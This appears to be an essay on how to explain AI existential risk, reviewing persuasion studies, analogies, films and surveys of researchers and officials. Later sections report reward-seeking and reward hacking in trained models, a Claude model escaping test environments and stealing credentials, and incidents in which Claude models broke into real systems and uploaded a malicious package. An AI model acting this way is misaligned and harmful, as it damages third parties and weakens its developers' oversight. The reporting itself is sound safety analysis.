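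### An argument about music did as well as arguments about extinction

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young describe an older, rougher test from 2024 that shows the need for care in measuring persuasion. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated it from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again.

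In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The arguments for risk raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Estimates were already high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was presented like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Apparently many people will call a paragraph compelling without checking whether it supports its conclusion, so a speaker shouldn't conclude much from an audience's praise for a comparison.

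In the poll, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates of the risk most. Arguments about a new kind of agent did less well, including one that presented AI as a second species, which is close to Russell's comparison with gorillas. This is weak evidence for comparing AI to companies rather than animals when speaking to the public, because only about 45 people would have read each argument if the poll divided respondents evenly among them.

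The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though people who warn about AI often use it. One reader suggested this was because the argument included experts' estimate of the chance of extinction, around 5%. A participant who had started at 11% or 24% might reasonably lower their estimate towards that figure. Quoting a probability can therefore reassure people who already thought the risk was higher.

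AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy and didn't check it carefully for errors. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. A speaker whose audience will also hear the other side can expect a similar result.

### A real incident in place of famous names

Engagious, an American research firm, ran two rounds of dial tests on longer messages, in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups, and summarised the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

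The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the three names with a plain account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the danger had sounded like conjecture in July but now seemed real.

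The firm's summary doesn't include dial scores or the number of participants. The firm also changed other parts of the script for the August version. For example, it added an admission that the risk sounds like Hollywood, and replaced the complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Even so, the strong reaction from people who hadn't been convinced by famous names is a good reason to try the incident first.

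Many campaigners recommend quoting famous people in AI. *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide by ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, suggests quoting Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us" and telling sceptics that the people who know the technology best are worried. Conservatives in the July focus groups weren't persuaded by this approach, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners may also wonder why those leaders keep building something they call so dangerous. Quoting independent scientists might work better, but Engagious didn't test that.

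The firm also tried a script in favour of faster AI development, which compared AI with an infinitely patient tutor for children. Participants didn't accept the comparison, perhaps partly because they were already worried about children's education and development.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested warnings about AI that differed in tone. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first focused on the danger, the second on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

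The fearful article raised people's sense of risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Fear was also the strongest driver of support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

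All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one produced the highest average, but the differences between them were too small to be reliable. Support seemed to depend more on readers' belief that regulation would work than on their fear. This suggests that a speaker who frightens an audience should also tell it what can be done, and it is some reason to prefer comparisons that include a remedy, such as aircraft safety, to ones that don't, such as an alien invasion.

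Roniger wrote only one article for each tone, so the results might reflect some other difference between the articles. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Her experiment didn't compare analogies, which she listed with technical explanations and sample scenarios as ways of conveying the risk of misalignment that still needed testing.

Noah Wilson came closer to testing an analogy. In a small pilot study, he gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on Ajeya Cotra's story of a child who inherits a huge company. The child has to hire an adult to run it and can't easily tell honest candidates from flatterers and schemers. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. But the study had no comparison group that read the same explanation without the story, so we can't tell how much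 the story contributed. Some participants may also have reported a change because the question prompted them to.

### Everyday harms first, or extinction first?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships. They hope public anger about these issues will lead to laws on safety tests, audits and liability, which could later also protect against catastrophe. They admit the laws might go no further than parental controls for chatbots.

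The main counterargument is that people who fear extinction should say so, and that the public can handle hearing it. Some survey evidence supports this. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked American voters when an AI company should face major financial penalties. They found that 70% supported penalties if the company's system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% did if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters judged each case separately, whereas Seismic made people choose between themes. People can therefore care a great deal about an AI out of control and still rank it below their jobs. A power cut is much easier to imagine than extinction, though, and voters give up nothing by approving of a fine.

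Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. In July, Engagious found that participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those policies could avoid mentioning extinction. But a ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who has heard only that AI may cause unemployment, and a parent can sign a petition about chatbots without learning why anyone thinks AI could end human control.

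Speakers can still begin with a familiar concern if it leads to the existential risk, but job losses and harm to children lead to different parts of the argument. AI that replaces workers is usually doing what its owners want, so unemployment illustrates growing capability, the first of the six claims. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager's despair is doing something its developers presumably didn't want, so it illustrates the second claim. Moving straight from lost jobs to a system with unintended goals changes the subject, and an attentive listener may feel tricked.

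The August script had a sensible order: current problems, the Hugging Face breach, future catastrophes, and then policies. The breach connects the present to the future because it happened to a real company and involved a system acting without permission. Engagious didn't test the same material in another order, so starting with the breach might work just as well.

ControlAI also advises people to begin with what a listener already cares about, and offers several comparisons. The most useful one for a general audience is with bridges and aeroplanes, which engineers have to show are safe because a failure could kill people. Nearly everyone has relied on both, neither belongs to a political party, and the comparison leads directly to a demand that voters can make. But it supports only the claim about collective action, because a bridge doesn't resist inspection and the engineers who check it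 know what loads it has to carry.

### When science fiction helps

Participants in the August focus groups named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which probably encouraged these answers. Speakers should expect films to come up anyway, because the experiment with *Jurassic Park* and other films suggested that people more easily recall a story that resembles the new situation on the surface.

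Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but that the heroes and killer robots make the subject seem to belong with superhero villains. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates probably depends on which part of the film people remember.

| Film | What carries over to AI | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | A computer with a mission kills crew members who plan to disconnect it | It seems to have humanlike feelings |
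| *I, Robot* | A system meant to protect people decides that it has to control them | Robot bodies do the fighting, and a hero defeats them |
| *Terminator* series | A defence system attacks when its operators try to switch it off | Most people remember the metal skeleton |
| *Maximum Overdrive* | Very little | Machines turn murderous after a comet passes |

*2001* is the most useful of these because the computer's motive is part of the plot. The computer has a job to finish, and the crew are about to stop it. *Terminator* has a similar idea in its backstory, but people will think of the robot first when a speaker mentions the series.

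Mentioning science fiction before any evidence discredits a warning, because listeners can then dismiss all of it as fiction. It does less harm after a real event. A listener who then says "that's like *2001*" has understood something, and the speaker can reply, "Yes, in that the computer kept going when people wanted it to stop. But nobody thinks these systems hate us." ControlAI warns its supporters against sounding as though they have read too much science fiction. Admitting the resemblance, as the August script did, may work better than avoiding it, because the audience will already have noticed it.

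Films also tend to end with people winning. An audience that thinks of *I, Robot* may accept that an AI system could seize control but still assume that people would regain it, so communicators need to explain separately why the damage could be irreversible.

### Are incidents replacing analogies?

The Hugging Face breach gave people in the focus groups evidence, which no analogy could have done. In 2024, a speaker who wanted to show that an AI system might act against its developers' wishes had mostly fables, laboratory results and embarrassing chatbots to cite, but by late 2026 they could describe a break-in. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though no poll can show how much of that worry came from the breach.

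Yet participants compared the incident to films as soon as they heard about it, so people still needed comparisons to understand what kind of thing had happened. Even a factual account contains metaphors. Engineers call a closed test environment a "sandbox", which makes the test sound like play. Journalists say that an AI "escaped" from one, which suggests a prisoner who longs for freedom, although a system might leave its test environment simply because what it needed to finish a task was outside.

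Incidents have also only partly replaced analogies. An audience can learn little from the breach about competition between companies or permanent damage, so a speaker often still needs a comparison to explain those claims. It is probably best to use the incident as the reason to believe something and the analogy to explain how it works.

### Putting the listener in the story

Speakers can also make a distant risk easier to grasp by describing what it would mean for the listener, without comparing it to anything. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this. A participant answers questions about their life, and the software uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which some event affects them. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes while a language model suggests phrases they can accept or ignore.

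The researchers tested personal stories about cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 participants, and about a cyberattack against satellites, with 894. They compared these with ready-made stories on the same subjects and with using the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the personal stories' average advantage in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

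| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action | Ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a personal story supported action more strongly than about 71% of those who read the ready-made one. For science funding, the figure is only 56%. The risk felt closer in both experiments, but opinions moved much more on satellites. The researchers suspect that people already had settled views about science funding. If so, personal stories about AI would work best with people who haven't yet made up their minds, a group that may be shrinking.

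Many participants who wrote about satellites discovered how much they depended on them, for example to pay by card. AI is also becoming part of everyday services without people noticing, so a speaker could ask listeners to go through a normal day and count the decisions they already leave to software. This would be a good introduction to gradual loss of control, but it works less well for extinction because nobody would be left to continue the story.

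Specific details both helped and hurt. Participants who wrote about science funding had to imagine waiting 14 months for a specialist. Some said this made the problem real, and others said they didn't believe it. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and stories about AI takeover will probably draw that complaint more often. Some participants also thought so much about their own predicament that they forgot the policy. A story about AI ruining somebody's week has to explain why it happened, or listeners will remember only the personal harm.

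Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the writing. They tested the software as a whole, so they can't say how much the personal details contributed. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which highly customised political messages worked no better than a single basic argument. That finding may be compatible with the experiments' results, since writing a story about oneself takes more effort than reading a tailored message. The researchers behind the software also warn that it could make an invented danger feel personal, so a vivid story is no better evidence than a vivid analogy.

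### "Training can produce goals nobody intended", for a general audience

A speaker with less than a minute could explain the second claim like this:

> Companies train an AI by repeatedly rewarding it for answers that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This is like a school that cares only about exam marks, where the school is the company and the AI is the pupil. Some pupils learn the subject, others just learn to pass exams, and their marks can look the same. Companies wanted chatbots to be helpful, for example, but some have already learned to flatter people instead. In July 2026, AI agents did something much worse and broke into another company's computers during a test. The school comparison shows why good test results don't prove that an AI learned what its makers wanted, but it doesn't show how bad this could get, because a pupil who crams isn't dangerous.

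The school comparison builds on ones that people already make. Participants in the metaphor study described AI as a child that learns from those around it, or a dog that learns tricks for rewards. The passage keeps that idea and adds that the learner may learn the wrong lesson. Nearly everyone has been a pupil, and many have crammed for an exam, so listeners can relate it to their own experience.

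The genie analogy would be shorter, but many people think of genies as helpful, and chatbots rarely take requests literally. A tiger cub would add the threat of attack, which belongs to the third claim. Contraception is a more exact example, but it requires explaining natural selection, and some Americans reject evolution.

The sentence that matches the school to the company and the pupil to the AI is worth including, even if it sounds obvious, because few of Gick and Holyoak's students applied the fortress story until someone told them to use it.

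The passage mentions flattery before the break-in because many listeners will have experienced it. The break-in shows that the problem goes beyond bad manners, and this kind of evidence impressed the August focus groups. The passage gives the break-in one sentence because a longer account would shift the focus from training to hacking.

The passage leaves out company leaders and probabilities of doom because both invite an argument about whom to trust. It also says that chatbots "learned to flatter", not that they "wanted" to, because its point doesn't depend on whether AI has desires. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a randomised test of whether humanlike wording affects opinions.

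A sceptic can answer that exams work fairly well, and that most pupils who pass have learned something. The passage allows for this by saying that only some pupils cram. The speaker can agree and ask how a school would find out which pupils had crammed. A teacher would set an unfamiliar problem, and developers do the same with AI, but a capable system might recognise the new problem as another exam.

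This passage doesn't mention extinction because it makes only one claim. The speaker will need to explain separately why an unintended goal could be fatal. A listener who asks "So what?" at this point has followed the argument, and the speaker can move on to the gorilla comparison.

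## Choosing comparisons for AI researchers and engineers

Someone who trains language models would probably object to comparing training to school. Pupils already have wants of their own and cram to save effort, but a new network has no wants, and training changes the mechanism that produces its answers. There is no separate agent behind that mechanism deciding how hard to study. The speaker could fairly reply that the comparison was only about test scores, but the discussion would already have shifted to pupils.

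An analogy explains a subject by comparing it to something the listener knows better. Researchers already know the subject, often better than the speaker does, so they learn less from an analogy and can check each point of the comparison. If the comparison is wrong, they may conclude that the speaker doesn't know how the systems work, and discount what the speaker says next.

Many AI researchers are wary of exaggeration before a talk on existential risk starts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024, of whom 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 5.1% named hype and 5.4% said that non-experts misunderstand AI. One respondent dismissed a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" and worried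 instead about how people use much less intelligent systems for their own benefit. If a speaker opens with a film robot, part of the audience may hear the kind of exaggeration they already resent.

The question behind the 3% asked for a single worry, so other respondents may also take the risk seriously. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Someone can give an estimate like that and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust such probabilities because asking for them assumes that people who build AI can foresee its consequences. Many researchers would agree, so quoting a famous colleague's estimate is unlikely to persuade them.

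### The Harvard book talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

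About 180 people came, and the two men could match both surveys for 89 of them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those figures are the midpoints of broad answer ranges, so the rise is only one step on the scale. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

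| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Among newcomers who had heard a little, 60% moved up and none moved down, while two of the ten self-described experts (20%) moved down and none moved up. This is very weak evidence that experts became less worried, because if people who change their minds are equally likely to go either way, two people will both go down a quarter of the time. It is somewhat better evidence that experts were hard to move. If each of the ten had had the audience's overall one-in-three chance of moving up, the chance that none would do so is only about 2%.

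"Expert" is misleading here, though, because the survey asked how much people had heard or read about arguments for existential risk, and "expert level" was the top answer. An engineer who had trained dozens of models could therefore rate lower than a philosopher who had read every book on the subject but never trained one. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh one of Kestin's questions, about whether models trained on human writing might be easier to align. A more mundane explanation for the eight whose views didn't change is that they had already heard the arguments.

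The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so its starting estimate of 50% is not evidence of what researchers or the public believe. There was also no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they ought to agree with a persuasive speaker after an hour with him, or because they were answering the same question a second time. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the rise is overstated. Everyone attended the same event, so we can't tell whether an analogy, a counterargument or Soares's manner caused the change.

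### Knowing the machinery but not the argument

A survey of people who work in the field found that many were unfamiliar with the technical concepts behind the argument. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. A third of respondents had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. All respondents were more familiar than that with machine-learning algorithms.

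Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People with the "tool" view thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People with the "agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and thought of future AI as more like a species. A speaker who calls AI a tool or a species therefore repeats one side's conclusion, and many listeners will hear it that way.

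Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Among survey respondents who knew about scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the strongest correlation between knowing a safety concept and any of these beliefs was −0.30, which accounts for only 9% of the variation. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of all respondents thought so. Worry may also lead people to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that supported the survey.

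The survey included a small experiment on persuasion. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which sets out the alignment problem;
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that is mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness";
- a *Wired* article that mentions neither existential risk nor human-level AI, as a control.

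None of the texts changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants did rate Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. It uses analogies, including the genie and King Midas, but first states the problem in terms of optimisation, which a researcher can assess without relying on the analogies. A system that optimises an objective covering only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad.

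Most complaints about the readings concerned evidence. One respondent saw "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, saying that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length physics allows.

### Eight readings and 28 researchers

Researchers had made similar complaints three years earlier. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, picked at random from those who had published papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers all read or watched the introductions in the same order and rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

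Participants most preferred a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Vael Gates, an essay by Sam Bowman, and pieces by John Schulman and Russell. The essay by Ajeya Cotra that contains her story of the child who inherits a company came near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and asked for empirical evidence. Members of the public seemed to respond better to Cotra's story in Noah Wilson's pilot study, so the same analogy may suit one audience and not the other.

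The ranking measures what researchers enjoyed, which may not be what changed their minds. Readers of Gates and Burns pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, so the posts may have ranked highest because they contain little that anyone would dispute. Another reader suspected that the authors' standing mattered, because a claim that seems speculative from a stranger can seem deep from a respected colleague. The fixed order may also have affected the ratings, and participants probably knew that Gates, whose talk came second, was running the survey.

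Steinhardt's post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* begins with cases from other sciences in which more of the same thing produces something new. For example, a small lump of uranium does little, but a large enough one sustains a chain reaction. The post then gives cases from machine learning. In one, a network had perfect accuracy on its training problems after 1,000 steps but almost none on new problems until about 100,000 steps, when it suddenly began to generalise. A reader who finds the uranium example irrelevant still has to account for the network's behaviour.

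Steinhardt's introduction to the series, *More Is Different for AI*, explains why thought experiments fare badly with this audience. His Engineering approach starts from problems that existing systems have, while his Philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems. He put the typical researcher's sympathy for the Philosophy approach at about 0%. He thought researchers were wrong about this, and he made his case to them by showing that trends in machine learning have often broken as systems grew.

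Since 2022, Field's experiment has measured beliefs before and after reading, which Gates and Burns did not do, and found no clear change. The empirical evidence that participants asked for also now exists, although neither survey shows whether it would persuade them.

### Barak's objections to the usual metaphors

The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses metaphors in his teaching and research, but thinks modern AI is too new for any one of them to capture. His *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) reviews the popular ones, including several that sceptics favour.

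He accepts that "stochastic parrot" is literally true of how developers train a language model, which is to predict the next piece of text. His objection is that skill at prediction says little about what else a model can do. If a model's average loss is $L$, it gives the correct next piece a typical probability of $e^{-L}$. For two versions of GPT-3, the smaller with 13 billion parameters and the larger with 175 billion, that gives

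$$e^{-1.97} \approx 14\% \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-1.73} \approx 18\%$$

Barak shows how a specialist can refute a comparison by checking what it seems to imply against a measurement. If models are parrots, a larger one should be only slightly better than a smaller one, but the larger model subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

He treats worried people's comparisons the same way. A literal-minded, wish-granting genie corresponds to over-optimisation, in which a system does well on a stand-in for the real objective but badly on the objective itself. Barak doubted that this problem would prove insurmountable, because it is familiar in machine learning and has standard remedies, such as stopping training early. That argument looks weaker now. Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) that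 the industry has no general solution to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward without doing the task as intended.

Barak likes the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, because it gives a good intuition for the scenario it describes. But he thinks the scenario is unlikely, since an intelligent system would probably see the danger of pursuing one goal so fanatically. It would help if more people separated how well an analogy explains a scenario from how likely the scenario is.

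His main complaint about the "new species" metaphor is that it generalizes from some AIs to all of them. He is sure somebody will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most powerful AIs will be like that. He also objects that intelligence is a collection of skills, so a bigger artificial brain needn't beat us at everything the way we beat chimpanzees. He is right to distinguish some from all, but the distinction may not be very reassuring. If a single creature-like system could take control, the question becomes whether the more tool-like systems would help people stop it.

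The last metaphor Barak discusses is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. He calls it a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can agree that AI is one.

He recommends replacing "AI is like X" with "This aspect of AI is like X", or with a statement about particular systems used in a particular way. Similarly, Steven Byrnes told David Manheim that whether a comparison with viruses is apt depends on the point it is meant to make. The longer wording also helps researchers because, once a speaker has named the aspect, they can often easily describe it directly and leave out X.

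### Evidence in place of analogy

Suppose the aspect is that good results in training don't reveal what a system has learned to pursue. A speaker can state the mechanism in terms of policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. For every training level $x$,

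$$\pi_{\text{coin}}(x) = \pi_{\text{right}}(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ is the policy of seeking the coin and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ the policy of running right. The two earn identical rewards, so the reward can't favour the intended one, and they differ only when somebody moves the coin. The agent is an AI system trained by reward, so the listener has very little mapping to do. The mechanism also suggests a remedy, which is to vary the coin's position during training, and a researcher will want to know why that wouldn't work for larger systems.

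One answer is that developers have to notice which proxy for the intended goal a model has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a particularly awkward proxy, doing whatever the grader seems to reward. Their simplest example is as short as a fable, but it actually happened. A user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

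For the main experiment they trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $r_1$ is how often the first copy writes compact loops and $r_2$ how often the second does, the measure is

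$$\text{grader gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

A model that ignores both parties scores about 0, one that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows the leadership scores −1. The researchers applied this measure at successive stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during training, while the gaps for pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate test, a late version's willingness to break a promise to its supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed graders reward.

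Højmark and colleagues checked the method on an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Even so, the o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model. The definition of reward-seeking also doesn't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it to get something else.

Qi, Wright and colleagues came closer to showing what causes such behaviour to spread. They trained a large Claude model in 80 environments, each a source of tasks and rewards, that they knew it could exploit by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never did any of this. But the trained model behaved well when no grader was apparent, and they found no sign of self-preservation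 or of plans beyond the current task. The experiment therefore supports the claim about unintended goals, but not the common additional claim that such a system will fight to survive. Listeners who have read the whole paper will stop trusting a speaker who reports only the attacks.

Incidents need the same care. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed the package.

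In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then tested that explanation by replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

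Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it recognised as real, apparently because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. The replays could separate these two beliefs.

| Change to the transcript | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
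| A direct note that access was prohibited | 0% |

Anthropic could not have learned which belief mattered by comparing the model with a burglar or an overeager employee. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript, so a sceptical engineer can look for a different explanation.

The incidents are good evidence that a model may pursue its assigned task past limits its developers wanted it to respect, but much weaker evidence that it will acquire a new aim of its own. Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything except the exercise, hid nothing and didn't work together, and that one of them repeatedly tried to give up. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in training.

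### Where analogies still help specialists

Analogies can suggest what to measure. Barak argued that deep learning resembles human learning more than it resembles statistics, and noted that if so, models should benefit a great deal from seeing easy material before hard material, as pupils do. In 2023 he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this benefit, but the comparison was still useful because it produced a testable prediction.

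The school comparison also leads to a prediction. A pupil who has learned history will give the same answer whoever marks the paper, while one who has learned to please examiners will change it when the examiner changes. Højmark and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. Cotra's story had also included candidates who do whatever earns approval, and what researchers criticized as speculation in 2022 could be plotted on a graph by 2026. Neither comparison was evidence, but both suggested where to look for it. The argument over human evolution has been similarly useful when it has led people to ask exactly how gradient descent differs from natural selection.

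Analogies are also a quick way to find where two specialists disagree. "Do you expect these systems to be more like tools or more like a new species?" is a poor survey question, but it works well in conversation if followed by "What would a tool never do?" If the answer is that a tool wouldn't resist being switched off, the two can discuss shutdown experiments. If the answer is that a tool has no goals, they can discuss what would count as a goal, which is probably where they disagree. They can stop using the analogies once they have found the disagreement.

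### "Training can produce goals nobody intended", for a technical audience

For the public, the school comparison carried the explanation and the evidence came after it. For researchers the mechanism can come first, followed by a result and its limits:

Two policies that behave identically on the training distribution get the same reward. An agent rewarded for reaching a coin that was always on the right learned to run right. Language models can learn a similar proxy, which is to do whatever they think the grader rewards. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this during an o3 training run with no safety training, by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what graders reward. Later checkpoints tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more than earlier ones, even when these conflicted with the stated preferences of users and developers. The result doesn't show that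 the released model behaves this way, or that any model would resist correction. I would worry less if somebody showed that safety training removes the effect even when the model thinks it isn't being graded.

The passage uses "proxy" where the claim uses "goal" because some researchers will object that a goal implies desires or plans. It mentions the training run and the missing safety training because a specialist would ask about both. The last sentence matters to people who suspect that no evidence could change the speaker's mind.

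An engineer may answer that this is ordinary distribution shift, in which a system encounters situations unlike its training data, and that more varied data will fix it. The speaker can agree about the coin example, because anyone can see where the agent runs. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader is harder to check, because it will also do well on the test of whether the fix worked. If the engineer thinks interpretability tools or hidden tests could distinguish such a model from one that has been fixed, they can design an experiment together to find out.

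## Choosing comparisons for legislators and officials

A legislator who takes a warning about AI seriously has to decide which committee should take it up, which agency should be in charge and what a law should require. A comparison can suggest answers before anyone has asked those questions. For example, the American military came to call the internet "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Matthijs Maas thinks the term helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. Foreign hackers were also attacking American networks, so the military might have set up a similar command even without the term.

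Many officials already want some kind of AI regulation. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 504 elected local officials in 2023. They found that 74% thought governments should regulate AI, up from 56% a year earlier, but 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Speakers addressing such officials should therefore think more about which remedy a comparison brings to mind than about whether it is alarming enough.

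### Product, weapon, utility or pathogen?

The table shows where four common comparisons lead in the United States. Other countries have their own agencies, but the pattern is similar.

| AI is like a… | Who would be in charge | What the law would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the courts | Set safety standards, order recalls, make makers pay for defects | Systems a company uses but never sells |
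| Weapon | Pentagon, and the Commerce and State departments | Control exports and limit who may have it | Systems that act without anyone's orders |
| Utility | State utility commissions | Control prices and guarantee supply | Nearly everything about loss of control |
| Pathogen | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Agriculture Department | Register laboratories, inspect them, require containment | Systems that work out how to get around containment |

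Calling AI a product is the least dramatic comparison and probably the easiest to legislate, because every country has product law. But Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* warns that product rules may not address risks that arise during development. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an evaluation, when there was no customer to protect and no product to recall.

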